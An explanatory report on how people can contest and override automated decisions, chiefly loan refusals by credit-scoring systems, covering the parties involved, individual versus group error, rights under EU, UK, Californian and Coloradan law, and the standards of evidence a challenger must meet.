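# Contesting and overriding automated decisions: what affected people, operators and developers can do

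## The people involved and the points at which a decision can be changed

An automated decision is a decision about a person that an organisation bases largely or wholly on a computer system's output. Banks make such decisions when they grant or refuse loans, employers when they sort job applications, and schools when they accuse a student of cheating because a detection program flagged the exam. Some of these decisions are wrong. Someone can correct a wrong decision by reversing it, which helps the person concerned, or by changing the system behind it, which alters how the organisation treats everyone it assesses with that system from then on.

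An automated decision involves four parties. The decision subject is the person the decision is about. She may never use the system herself; a loan applicant, for example, fills in a form and later gets a letter. The deployer is the organisation, such as a bank, that uses the system to make decisions about people. The operator is the deployer's employee who sees the output and may accept, change or reject it. The developer builds or supplies the system (the EU's AI Act uses the word "provider"). A bank that builds its own credit model is both developer and deployer.

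When a system's developer and operator are separate companies, each can say the other is responsible. Job seekers sued the software firm Workday, alleging that its applicant-screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday answered that it only supplied software and that its client employers made the hiring decisions. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026), a study of 43 real disputes over AI systems, reports that the court rejected that argument. The case remains unresolved.

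### One application, from form to refusal

A loan application passes from data through a model to a score, and the bank compares the score with a cut-off, decides, and leaves the applicant to live with the effect. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, give a notation that shows where this can go wrong. The bank wants to know whether the applicant will repay (y = 1) or not (y = 0), and it cannot observe that in advance. So it works from features x, such as salary and existing debt. People with those features repay with some true probability p(x), and the bank's rule is to approve when that probability exceeds a cut-off τ. But the bank has no access to p. It has a model's estimate, p̂, and it has the features as recorded, x̃, which may contain mistakes. The applicant therefore gets a loan if

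p̂(x̃) > τ

and a refusal otherwise.

The recorded data, x̃, are the one part of this that the decision subject knows better than anyone else. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) imagine a bank that rejects a mortgage applicant because her debt-to-income ratio is too high, but the ratio on file is wrong because of a clerical error, a wrong formula or outdated figures. They propose a simple remedy, which is that the bank should show applicants their record, ask whether it is correct, and rerun the application if it is not. Both the applicant and the deployer can therefore act at this point. The developer has acted earlier, by choosing which features the system uses and which past loans the model learns from.

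The developer controls the model. A single applicant cannot change it, while a bank that bought it can complain to the supplier or stop using it. An operator can question an applicant's score and ask for more documents, but the same model will score the next applicant whatever she concludes.

The next point is the cut-off, which the deployer usually sets. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) lists the institution's appetite for risk, product design, market conditions and supervisors' demands as factors that may influence the choice. None of these is a fact about the applicant. If the bank raises the cut-off, it refuses more people who would have repaid, but if it lowers the cut-off, it lends to more people who default. Freiesleben and colleagues call setting the cut-off an ethical decision because of this trade-off.

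When the decision is made, the operator can override the output if the bank allows it and she resists the well-known tendency to agree with the machine. Overrides do not always favour the applicant. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) mentions lenders who manually reject people with a County Court Judgment (a British court order over an unpaid debt) whom the scorecard would have accepted. The decision subject can also challenge the decision at this point. Afterwards, the deployer can only address the effect, by reopening the case or paying for the loss. Refusals also affect other people, because the bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and so builds its next model from the records of those it accepted.

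The notation also shows an awkward case, in which the record is accurate and the model correctly estimates that people like this applicant mostly default, but she would have repaid. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a refusal "normatively" incorrect because it misjudges what she would have done, but "epistemically" correct because her features warranted it under the bank's own rule. She cannot point to an error in the record or the model, but a fact about herself that the bank never took into account might help her.

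### The user-led and the developer-led route

The user-led route corrects single decisions and is started by a decision subject or an operator. The developer-led route corrects the system itself, which changes many decisions at once. These labels are used here to sort practices and are not settled legal terms. They also do not fit every case exactly. The decision subject is often not a user of the system, and a bank that moves its cut-off is taking the developer-led route because it changes many outcomes at once, even if the company that built the model is not involved.

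Changing an individual decision and changing the system that produced it are best treated as separate routes, because success on one can leave the other untouched. Arkansas used an algorithm to allot hours of home care to people on Medicaid, the American public health insurance for those with low incomes, and nearly half of the recipients had their care cut substantially. Pi and colleagues report that when some recipients sued, the state granted exceptions or adjustments to individual plaintiffs but resisted a system-wide audit or a change to the algorithm. This helped the plaintiffs, but recipients who had not sued had to wait until lawsuits and public outcry led the state to abandon the system. The reverse also happens when a developer repairs a model but nobody reopens its earlier refusals.

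People often start on the first route and end up on the second. Across the 43 disputes, Pi and colleagues found that people who began by contesting a concrete harm, such as one unfair decision, typically went on to contest the system's design and the conduct of the organisation behind it.

### An early map of where to intervene

In *Contestable AI by Design*, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022) tried to identify all the points where an organisation can allow intervention. They searched the literature from 2016 to 2021 for concrete proposals and sorted them into five features of a system and six practices of the people who develop and run it. They use "contestability" to mean openness to human intervention throughout a system's life, including its design.

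A bank that automates its decisions on applications can illustrate these features. Built-in safeguards limit what the system can do alone; for example, the bank could check each refusal with a second system, run by an outsider, and send disagreements to a person. Interactive control lets an operator correct an output, or lets the applicant add context that the form left out. Explanations tell the applicant how the bank reached the decision and why the bank considers it a good one. Human review and intervention requests let her object to a reviewer who has the authority to change the result. Tools for scrutiny, mostly documentation and performance figures, let outsiders examine the system as a whole.

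Ex-ante safeguards are the earliest of the practices and require the developer to assess likely impacts before building anything. Next come what Alfrink and colleagues call agonistic approaches, in which people the system will affect can dispute how the designers represent them in data, on the understanding that the two sides may go on disagreeing. Quality assurance during development includes testing the system for bias and other problems. Quality assurance after deployment means monitoring results and treating appeals and corrections as information about the system. The two routes can join at this stage, because the developer can then learn from an operator's override. Risk mitigation (chiefly training the staff who use the system) and third-party oversight by regulators or civil-society groups continue throughout the life cycle.

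Alfrink and colleagues acknowledge that they based their framework on a small sample of papers, that many of those papers do not rest on empirically validated interventions, and that the framework has yet to be tested in practice. It identifies places to intervene but does not show whether intervening there works. A later article, *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025), values the framework's attention to practices but argues that it lacks detail on organisational governance, such as record-keeping, incident reporting and clear responsibility among managers and staff. That criticism seems fair, since a bank can install an appeal button without making anyone responsible for answering appeals.

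### Contestation, recourse and other remedies

Huang and Grote think the broad sense of contestability conflates two tasks. Showing that a model is fit for use on a whole population takes statistical expertise and evidence about its track record, while showing that one refusal was wrong takes information about one person, in a form that a layperson can use. They reserve the word for the second task, and this narrower sense is more useful for following a single case. To contest a decision, in this sense, is to claim that a decision already made is wrong and demand its reversal. For example, a loan applicant contests a refusal when she tells the bank that it rests on a debt she does not owe and that the bank should grant the loan.

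An applicant who seeks recourse accepts the refusal as valid and changes something, for example by paying off a loan, before applying again. Huang and Grote describe recourse as forward-looking and cooperative, and contestation as backward-looking and adversarial. For recourse, she needs to know what she can change, such as her debts. To contest the refusal, she may need to know about the effect of something she can't change, for example that the bank would have approved the same application from someone younger or of another race. A bank that only advises her on how to do better next time doesn't tell her whether it treated her properly, and it puts the burden of change on her. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) points out that this burden can be uneven, because a lender can satisfy the standard fairness criteria while refused applicants in one group need systematically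 more effort than those in another to win approval later.

Other remedies resemble contestation but do less or serve a different purpose. If a bank corrects an applicant's data by deleting a wrongly recorded debt, the refusal still stands until someone reruns the application. Opting out happens before the decision, for example when an applicant asks a loan officer to assess her without the score. Compensation pays for losses, such as the extra interest a refused applicant paid to a more expensive lender, but does not by itself get her the loan.

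### Harm to one person and harm to a group

A decision can wrong an individual in at least two ways. The input may be wrong, as with the mortgage applicant's ratio, or the person may be an unusual case, where every entry is accurate but the pattern the model learned does not hold. Huang and Grote give the example of a vegan whom a hospital's model puts at high risk of chronic fatigue, presumably because vegan diets tend to be low in iron. He has thalassemia, a blood disorder that in his case leaves him with too much iron. If the model is right 95 per cent of the time, he has to argue that his case is among the 5 per cent it gets wrong.

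A system harms a group when it makes errors more often for that group's members than for other people. In an invented example, a lender uses the same system to process 10,000 applications, 8,000 from group A and 2,000 from group B. A refusal is wrongful if the applicant would have repaid the loan.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Approved | 6,400 | 1,200 |
| Refused | 1,600 | 800 |
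| Refused, would have repaid | 400 | 300 |
| Refused, would not have repaid | 1,200 | 500 |
| Wrongful refusals per 100 applicants | 5 | 15 |

An applicant in B is three times as likely as one in A to meet with a wrongful refusal. (Counted per 100 refusals instead of per 100 applicants, the figures are 25 and 37.5, so B still fares worse, but by a factor of one and a half instead of three.)

The 2,400 refusals differ in the harm they involve. The 300 applicants in B who would have repaid were wronged individually and are also part of a pattern that disfavours their group. The 400 in A who would have repaid suffered the same individual wrong without such a pattern. The lender was right about each of the other 500 in B, although it errs more often for their group. The remaining 1,200 applicants, all in A, suffered neither kind of harm.

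Winning individual cases and removing the disparity are therefore different tasks. The lender wrongly refused 300 people in B, but would have wrongly refused only 100 if its error rate there had matched its rate in A. Each of the 300 can argue that the lender misjudged her, but she cannot show that she is one of the extra 200, because that number comes only from comparing the two rates.

Nobody can infer the rates from a single case either. Huang and Grote point out that an applicant has grounds to contest her refusal if the lender would have approved her had she been of another race, all else equal, but that this does not yet establish discrimination against her group as a whole. A model that performs similarly across groups may also still discriminate against her.

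A real lender could not fill in the last three rows of that table, because they depend on how refused applicants would have repaid loans they never received. Refused applicants can be the majority. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses a set of 390,644 applications for 2012 from the public files of the American lender LendingClub. Of these, 53,367 became loans and 337,277, or 86 per cent, were rejected.

A lender cannot detect wrongful refusals by looking only at the applicants it approved, as Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*. A common fairness test takes everyone who would repay and compares the share approved in each group. If the test includes only approved applicants, that share is 100 per cent in both groups, so the measured gap is always zero. The lender in the example would find no wrongful refusals among its 6,400 borrowers in one group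 and 1,200 in the other.

There are partial ways to find out how refused applicants would have repaid. Kozodoi and colleagues had a rare sample of small loans that a lender had approved at random. Such a sample shows how a cross-section of all applicants repays, but collecting it means lending to people the lender would normally turn away. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) uses refused applicants' records on their other borrowing; more than 90 per cent of the applicants it covers had at least one loan product on their credit report. This method is cheaper, but how someone handles a credit card is only an indirect measure of how they would have handled the loan they were refused.

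## What an affected person can demand by law

When the lender in the example wrongly refuses an applicant, her legal rights depend mostly on where she lives. In the European Union she can use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, and in some cases the AI Act. The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after Brexit but rewrote its article on automated decisions in 2025. The United States has no general federal law on automated decisions. California and Colorado have written their own rules, which both start on 1 January 2027 but have very different thresholds (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

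In each place, the applicant needs to know whether the law covers the lender's refusal, what the lender must tell and show her, who must review her case, how long this may take, and who can force the lender to comply. Coverage is the biggest problem, because several of these laws protect her only if no human had a real part in the decision.

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If the organisation relies on the contract or on consent, Article 22(3) gives the person at least the right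 to have a human intervene, to express their point of view and to contest the decision.

A lender could try to avoid these rules by having an officer click "confirm" on every refusal and then claiming that a person decided. The EU's data protection authorities anticipated this in their 2018 joint guidelines, which count a person's involvement only if she has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. The test is sensible, but it depends on what happened inside the bank, which the applicant cannot observe. An officer who opens every file and nearly always agrees with the score would probably pass it on paper.

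The Court of Justice of the European Union closed part of this gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a large German credit agency (C-634/21). A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked the agency how it had calculated their credit score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the data it used and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued, much as Workday did when job seekers sued it, that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

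If the Court had accepted that argument, nobody would have owed the applicant an explanation. The bank that made the decision did not know how the score was calculated, and SCHUFA, which did know, said it had made no decision. The Court therefore held that producing the score is an automated decision when the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract.

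It is unclear how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the ruling to apply. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. It is harder to say whether the ruling would cover a bank whose officers overturn one low score in five. The ruling also applies less clearly when a bank calculates the score itself, because no second company then holds the missing information. The dispute is then again about whether the officer had a real part in the decision.

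Under Article 86 of the AI Act, a person can demand an explanation of a decision if a deployer based it on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes most credit scoring, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision does not have to be solely automated, so she has this right even when a human made the final decision. The article does not give her a right to a review.

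There is also some doubt about when Article 86 starts to apply. The AI Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but in 2026 the EU postponed the duties attached to Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The European Commission's proposal for that amendment postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so under that wording it kept its original date. However, the postponed sections include Article 6, which classifies Annex III systems as "high-risk", so a bank could argue that Article 86 covers no systems until December 2027. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers to Annex III directly, and that legislators could have named Article 86 if they had wanted to delay it. Her reading seems more natural, but she would be unwise to rely on it alone when the GDPR also gives her a right to an explanation.

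Article 22 of the GDPR may change too. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to turn it into a list of circumstances that permit automated decisions, and to let a company automate a decision necessary for a contract even where a person could have made it. The Council of the European Union, where the member states' governments meet, began revising the proposal early in 2026, and its *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) went to national delegations on 20 February. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a European network of digital-rights groups, concludes that the Council draft appears to drop the change to Article 22, and EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* repeats the point. EDRi opposed the change, so it had every reason to object if the draft had kept it. That was an early draft, however, and the European Parliament must also agree to any amendment. The present Article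 22 applies until both institutions adopt one.

### Britain, California and Colorado

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which came into force in February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The articles therefore still cover a refusal if an officer merely clicked "confirm".

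In exchange, the UK gave up the general restriction, so a British lender may now automate a refusal on most of the usual legal grounds for using personal data, including its own legitimate interests, as long as it provides certain safeguards. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity. The Act leaves "meaningful" to be worked out in practice, and Article 22D allows a minister to specify by regulation what does or does not qualify. In AI guidance written under the older article, the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, expects a reviewer to weigh the recommendation, consider other factors and have real authority to depart from it. British courts may take the SCHUFA ruling into account but do not have to follow it.

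California uses a similar test to decide whether a business is covered at all. The state privacy agency's regulations under the California Consumer Privacy Act apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't apply to a business if a person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. An employer whose manager meets these conditions therefore owes the job applicant nothing under these rules, even if the manager's conclusions closely follow the ranking.

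California's regulations list lending among the decisions they cover, but the state privacy act they implement exempts personal information that falls under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal law on financial privacy. That law covers much of what a bank collects from a loan applicant. A Californian who is refused a loan may therefore find that the state's rules hardly apply to her bank, although they apply to her landlord and her employer.

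For employees, the state legislature went further in SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which it sent to Governor Newsom in late summer 2026. The bill covers only discipline and dismissal and would take effect on 1 July 2027. According to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), it prohibits employers from relying solely on an automated system for these decisions and requires human review when they rely on one primarily. The second rule matters more in practice, since few employers would admit to relying solely on a system.

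The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed in May 2026, covers a much wider range of decisions. It applies if the system's output was more than a trivial factor in the decision and affected the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking the person. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) notes that the act has no general exemption for decisions that a human reviews.

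The state's Department of Law has made it even harder for a company to avoid the law by having a person nominally make the decision. Under an October draft of its rules, the department would presume that a score had materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw the score and the decision matched it, and the company would have to prove otherwise (National Law Review, *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus*, 2026). The department adopted its final rules on 19 November. Under these, an output may count as a material influence if the person responsible for the decision reviews it, or if the company uses it to narrow down the information that person considers (Barnes & Thornburg, *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers*, 2026).

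Colorado's act has different gaps, including fraud prevention, advertising and most decisions by health-care organisations. It lists public benefits as a covered field, but Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports the department's view that the act does not apply to state and local governments. On that view, a state agency that used an algorithm to cut home care, as Arkansas did, would owe the recipients nothing under this law.

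### What the lender must tell her and show her

Under the GDPR, a lender has to tell people in advance that it makes decisions covered by Article 22. On request, it must also give the applicant her personal data and "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years lawyers disagreed about whether that phrase meant a general description of the system or an account of the individual result.

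The Court of Justice settled much of that dispute in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer's finances as too weak. The Court held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data to reach that result. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because the customer could not understand either well enough to challenge the outcome.

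The Court suggested that one acceptable explanation would be to tell the person to what extent different data would have led to a different result. For example, a lender might tell an applicant that it would have approved her if her monthly debt payments had been €200 lower. This could help her get approved in future, but it helps her contest the refusal only if it draws her attention to an error, such as the lender counting a debt she has already paid off.

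The Court also ruled on trade secrets, which SCHUFA had relied on. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interest against the applicant's. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. This helps applicants, although they face another round of proceedings before they see anything.

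UK law keeps the same right of access, and Article 22C adds a duty to give people information about significant automated decisions made about them. California requires businesses to notify people before using a covered system and, on request, to explain the system's logic and how the business used the output to reach its decision. SB 947 would let workers learn whether an employer had used AI to discipline or dismiss them and ask for the data behind the decision, according to *The California tech bills passed in session’s final hours* (2026).

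Colorado law requires a lender to give the applicant the basic facts without being asked. The lender must notify her beforehand, but a prominent public notice is enough, and she may never read it. If the lender refuses her, it has thirty days to send her a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it. It must also explain how she can find out the system's name, its developer and the sources of her data, and how she can have the data corrected and the decision reviewed.

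The first draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), published in August, required these letters to be specific. A lender could not write that an applicant had failed to meet its "internal standards", but it could name her credit score and length of employment. If a risk score was one of the main reasons, the letter had to state the score and the data behind it. If a credit score of 580 meant automatic refusal, the letter had to disclose that. If the lender had inferred something about her, such as her socioeconomic status from her address and job history, it had to identify the inference and the data. The October draft kept most of these requirements.

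Under the August draft, a company would fail to comply if it could not explain how its system influenced a decision or could not accurately give the main reasons. A lender could not use the complexity of its model as an excuse, and it would have a reason to avoid buying a model its own staff could not explain. But the draft, like the act, allowed companies to withhold trade secrets as long as they told the applicant they were doing so. Colorado has no equivalent of the European procedure in which a court or authority examines the secret.

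The federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act already requires lenders in the United States to give reasons for refusing credit. Colorado lets them use that federal notice to meet its own notice requirement too, if they add the missing information about the system and the applicant's rights. The August draft applied this to a refused personal loan, so an applicant in Colorado may receive one letter instead of two.

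Access to the data also lets her correct it, but the General Assembly expressly excluded opinions, predictions and scores from the duty to correct. In the notation of the lending example, she can make the lender fix the recorded features x̃ but not the estimate p̂ that it calculates from them. Correction helps her if, for example, a debt on her file belongs to someone else. If every entry is accurate and the model's estimate is still wrong, she must ask for a review instead.

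### Who has to look again

The GDPR says little about the reviewer. Article 22(3) entitles the applicant to human intervention "on the part of the controller", meaning the organisation that decides how to use her data, which is usually the lender. The guidelines of 2018 require the same authority of a reviewer, who should also take into account anything the applicant supplies. Nothing in the article requires the reviewer to be independent of whoever approved the first decision. (Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, concerns how developers must design high-risk systems and gives the applicant no right of her own.)

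Once a decision falls within the law, Article 22C gives UK applicants much the same right to a review as EU applicants have. The lender must allow the applicant to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

In California, a consumer can opt out before a covered business uses an automated system to make a decision about her, and the business must then decide in some other way. The business need not offer this choice if it lets her appeal to a human reviewer who considers what she submits and has the authority to overturn the decision. Separate exceptions apply to some decisions about hiring and the allocation of work. Many businesses will presumably prefer to offer the appeal, because only people unhappy with a result will use it, whereas anyone could opt out.

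Colorado has the most detailed definition of the four. For a "meaningful human review", the General Assembly requires a reviewer who

- has the authority to approve, change or override the decision
- considers the relevant primary evidence that is available
- has training in how to conduct the review
- does not default to the system's output
- has enough information to understand what the output is for, its limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it.

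The requirement to look at primary evidence is particularly useful because pay slips and bank statements may show a reviewer that the record is wrong. With only the score and a list of reasons, the reviewer can just check whether they fit together. The August draft went further. According to the law firm Seyfarth, it said the reviewer should be independent of the original decision-maker where feasible, should not be that person's subordinate, and should be able to do the review without the system's help.

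But the applicant is entitled to all this only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the act does not define the phrase. The Colorado Department of Law (2026) said its rules were partly meant to clarify it. According to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), the relevant factors in the final version include the possible harm to the consumer, the cost of the review, its technical feasibility and the availability of qualified staff. A company that declines a review on these grounds must support its decision with specific evidence.

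Putting the burden on the company matters because an applicant could never prove what a review would cost the bank. Even so, the list allows a bank that has hired few reviewers to cite a shortage of qualified staff that it created itself. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* explains that the August draft presumed a review was due when a decision denied someone a basic need in a severe and irreversible way. Most personal loan refusals would not meet that description.

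### Deadlines and enforcement

An organisation in the EU has one month to answer a request under the GDPR, which it can extend by two months if the request is complex or it has received many. The UK sets the same time limits for access requests, but Article 22C sets no separate deadline for completing a review. California gives a business forty-five days to answer an access request, which it can extend to ninety. The American Financial Services Association's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189) Rules* (2026), a comment from a lenders' trade group, welcomed the adoption in Colorado's August draft of California's deadlines of ten days to acknowledge a request and forty-five days to respond.

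On that timetable, an applicant in Colorado might wait thirty days for the letter and another forty-five for an answer to her request. If she needs a car to get to work, she may have borrowed from a more expensive lender by then. Colorado's October draft required companies to pause the adverse outcome, where possible, while they corrected the data. A pause helps a borrower whose bank is about to send her account to debt collectors, but it does little for someone who never received the loan.

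The regimes differ most in who can act when the lender ignores her. In the EU she can complain to the data protection authority, sue the lender and claim compensation for the damage, and a non-profit organisation can represent her. UK applicants can also complain to the regulator or go to court. The AI Act offers a weaker remedy. Article 85 lets anyone complain to the authority that supervises AI products, but the authority only has to take the complaint into account in its supervision, and the complainant cannot demand a decision on her own case.

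Under the Californian regulations, an affected person depends on the privacy agency or the state attorney general for enforcement, since the privacy act allows private lawsuits only over certain data breaches. In Colorado, only the attorney general can enforce the act's disclosure and review duties. If he thinks a company can fix a violation, he must first notify it and give it sixty days to do so, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. This requirement expires in 2030.

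A company that ignores one applicant's request is therefore unlikely to face a penalty for it. The General Assembly assumed that the Department of Law would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time post to implement the act in 2026–27, and it appropriated $46,190. The department can also draw on its existing staff, but it will have to choose its cases, and a lender's refusal to review a single loan decision will rarely be the most pressing.

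For now, the attorney general cannot enforce the act. The AI company xAI challenged Colorado's AI law in federal court, and the two sides jointly asked for an order suspending enforcement. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has twenty-eight days from the adoption of the final rules to ask the court to block the act, which puts the deadline at 17 December 2026. Under the order, the attorney general cannot enforce the act until fourteen days after the court rules on that request. Companies must still comply from 1 January, but the order suspends all enforcement because only the attorney general can enforce the act. If the act let applicants sue, the order would not have stopped them.

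They do keep their rights under other laws. An applicant who believes the lender discriminated against her can still sue under state or federal anti-discrimination law, and complying with the new act is not a defence. Colorado also addressed the problem in the Workday case by requiring courts in discrimination suits to divide fault between developer and deployer according to what each contributed. A contract that makes one of them cover liability for the other's discriminatory conduct is generally void. However, a developer is not liable for a use it neither intended nor advertised.

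### Patterns that individual rights do not reach

Each of these rights belongs to one person and concerns one decision. In the lending example, an applicant from group B who uses all of them will learn her data, her score and the main reasons for her refusal, but not that the lender wrongly refuses people in her group three times as often as people in group A. A reviewer who reconsiders her file need not compare the groups.

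Suppose all 300 people in B who would have repaid asked for a review and won. The lender would have to make 300 loans, but it could then run the same model with the same cut-off on the next 10,000 applicants and produce the same disparity. In reality, many of the 300 would not ask, because they would not know they had been misjudged.

Colorado's first AI law, passed in 2024, would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and deployers to assess the impact of their systems every year. The state repealed the law before it took effect. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) explains that the replacement keeps neither duty. The new law gives individuals a clearer right to have a decision reviewed, but it lacks the duties that might have exposed a disparity.

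Europe has better tools for collective action. Consumer organisations can bring representative actions over breaches of the GDPR, and people can complain under the AI Act about a system that has never assessed them. Anti-discrimination law on both sides of the Atlantic can also address group disparities in some circumstances. But all of these claims need evidence about many applicants, which the right of access does not provide. A group could pool its members' letters, but people who write to their bank are unlikely to be a fair sample of those it refused.

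### The objection from cost and delay

Businesses object, with some reason, that stronger rights would make decisions slower and more expensive. If all 2,400 refused applicants in the example asked for a review and each review took an hour, the lender would need 2,400 hours of trained staff time, including 1,700 hours for people it had been right to refuse. The lender would recover the cost, perhaps through higher interest rates, and approved borrowers would pay part of it.

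The US Chamber of Commerce asked Colorado to delay the duties until at least twelve months after publishing the final rules (Crenshaw 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). It complained that the Department of Law had produced no quantitative analysis of compliance costs, and that the department's promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" was too vague for businesses to plan around. The complaint about timing is reasonable, since the department adopted the rules only six weeks before the act takes effect.

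The missing figures weaken the objection as well as the rules, because nobody can say that human review costs too much without an estimate of the cost. Anyone could request a cost-benefit analysis within five days of the proposed rules' publication, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page. Crenshaw wanted the state to delay everything or, failing that, to stagger the duties and start with those that matter most, such as human review.

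Three consumer groups, including the American privacy organisation EPIC, instead asked Colorado for stronger rules. A wrongful refusal also costs money, and without a right to review the applicant bears that cost alone. The 2,400 hours are also a maximum, because only people who ask receive a review. A lender can reduce the number further by showing applicants their records before it decides, as Huang and Grote proposed, to catch clerical errors before they lead to a refusal. The commercial-reasonableness test could be a fair compromise if the attorney general insists on the specific evidence the rules require. If he accepts general claims about cost, lenders will be able to decline almost any review of an ordinary loan.

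The table lists what a refused loan applicant can demand under each regime as of early December 2026. It leaves out SB 947, which concerns only employees.

| | EU | UK | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law cover her refusal? | GDPR: yes, if no human had a real part in it or the bank drew strongly on an agency's score. AI Act: yes, if the bank relied on a listed high-risk system | Yes, if there was no meaningful human involvement | Only if no qualified human was involved; much bank data is exempt | Yes, if the output was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome |
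| What must the lender tell her unasked? | That it makes such decisions | That it makes such decisions, and information about hers | That it will use the system | That it uses the system; after a refusal, the system's role and her rights |
| What may she see on request? | Her data and an explanation of her result; under the AI Act, the system's role in the decision | Her data and the logic involved | The system's logic and how the business used the output | Her data and its sources, and the system's name and developer |
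| Who must look again? | A person with authority to change the decision | A person whose involvement is meaningful | A person with authority to overturn it, if the business offers an appeal instead of an opt-out | A trained person with authority to override it, where commercially reasonable |
| By when? | One month, or up to three | One month for access, or up to three; no set deadline for review | 45 days for access, or up to 90 | 30 days for the letter; 45 days for requests in the August draft |
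| Who can enforce it? | The applicant in court, and the data protection authority | The applicant in court, and the regulator | The privacy agency and the attorney general | The attorney general alone, whom a court order currently restrains |

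## Evidence that can overturn a decision

The law may give a refused applicant her data, an explanation and a reviewer, but she still has to persuade the reviewer. How much evidence she needs depends on whether she wants a review or a reversal. Huang and Grote distinguish two standards. Information meets the triggering standard if it shows a serious enough possibility of error to start a review, and the overturn standard if it is enough to reverse the decision. A pay slip that contradicts the income on a loan applicant's file would normally trigger a review. To overturn the refusal, she would also have to show that the lender would have approved her at her real income.

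Huang and Grote adopt the triggering standard, since they count asking for a review or a rerun as contesting a decision. This is reasonable for laypeople, who often start with little more than a suspicion. But meeting that standard only gets the applicant a review, and much of the enthusiasm for explaining automated decisions depends on ignoring what happens in that review.

### Four levels of error

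Freiesleben and colleagues are more exact about what a challenger has to prove. They compare three decisions about the same applicant, here in the notation of the lending example:

- The normatively correct decision is to approve her if she would repay (y = 1).
- The epistemically correct decision is to approve her if her true features warrant it, p(x) > τ.
- The actual decision is to approve her if the model's estimate from her file is above the cut-off, p̂(x̃) > τ.

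A loan applicant has normative grounds to contest a refusal if she would have repaid the loan, and epistemic grounds if her true features warranted approval. Two weaker levels concern applicants who resemble her. A decision is "somewhere contestable" if the lender would decide wrongly about someone with similar features. A model is "somewhere inaccurate" if its estimate for someone similar is wrong, even if the error doesn't change any decision.

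| Level, strongest first | What the applicant shows | Evidence that can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative | She would have repaid | Facts the model never saw |
| Epistemic | Her true features warranted approval | Wrong entries in her record; equally good models that disagree about her |
| Somewhere contestable | The lender would decide wrongly about someone similar | Counterfactual explanations; anchors |
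| Somewhere inaccurate | The model's estimate is wrong for someone similar | LIME |

If the record is accurate, each of the lower three levels implies the one below it, because a wrong decision about the applicant is also a wrong decision in her neighbourhood and requires a wrong estimate. The top level does not imply the others. A refusal can be normatively wrong but epistemically correct, and the reverse happens if the lender misreads an applicant's features but, by luck, refuses someone who would have defaulted. Normative error ranks highest because the lender cares about repayment. But nobody can observe repayment when the lender decides, so in practice the two sides argue about what the evidence warrants.

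### Explanations and the people next door

Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, call explanations the necessary foundation for contesting a decision. The usual idea is that a loan applicant can expose a mistake by finding a conflict between the explanation and a rule of thumb about lending. Freiesleben and colleagues examine this idea for three common methods and conclude that, even if the rule of thumb is right, the conflict establishes only the two lowest levels of error.

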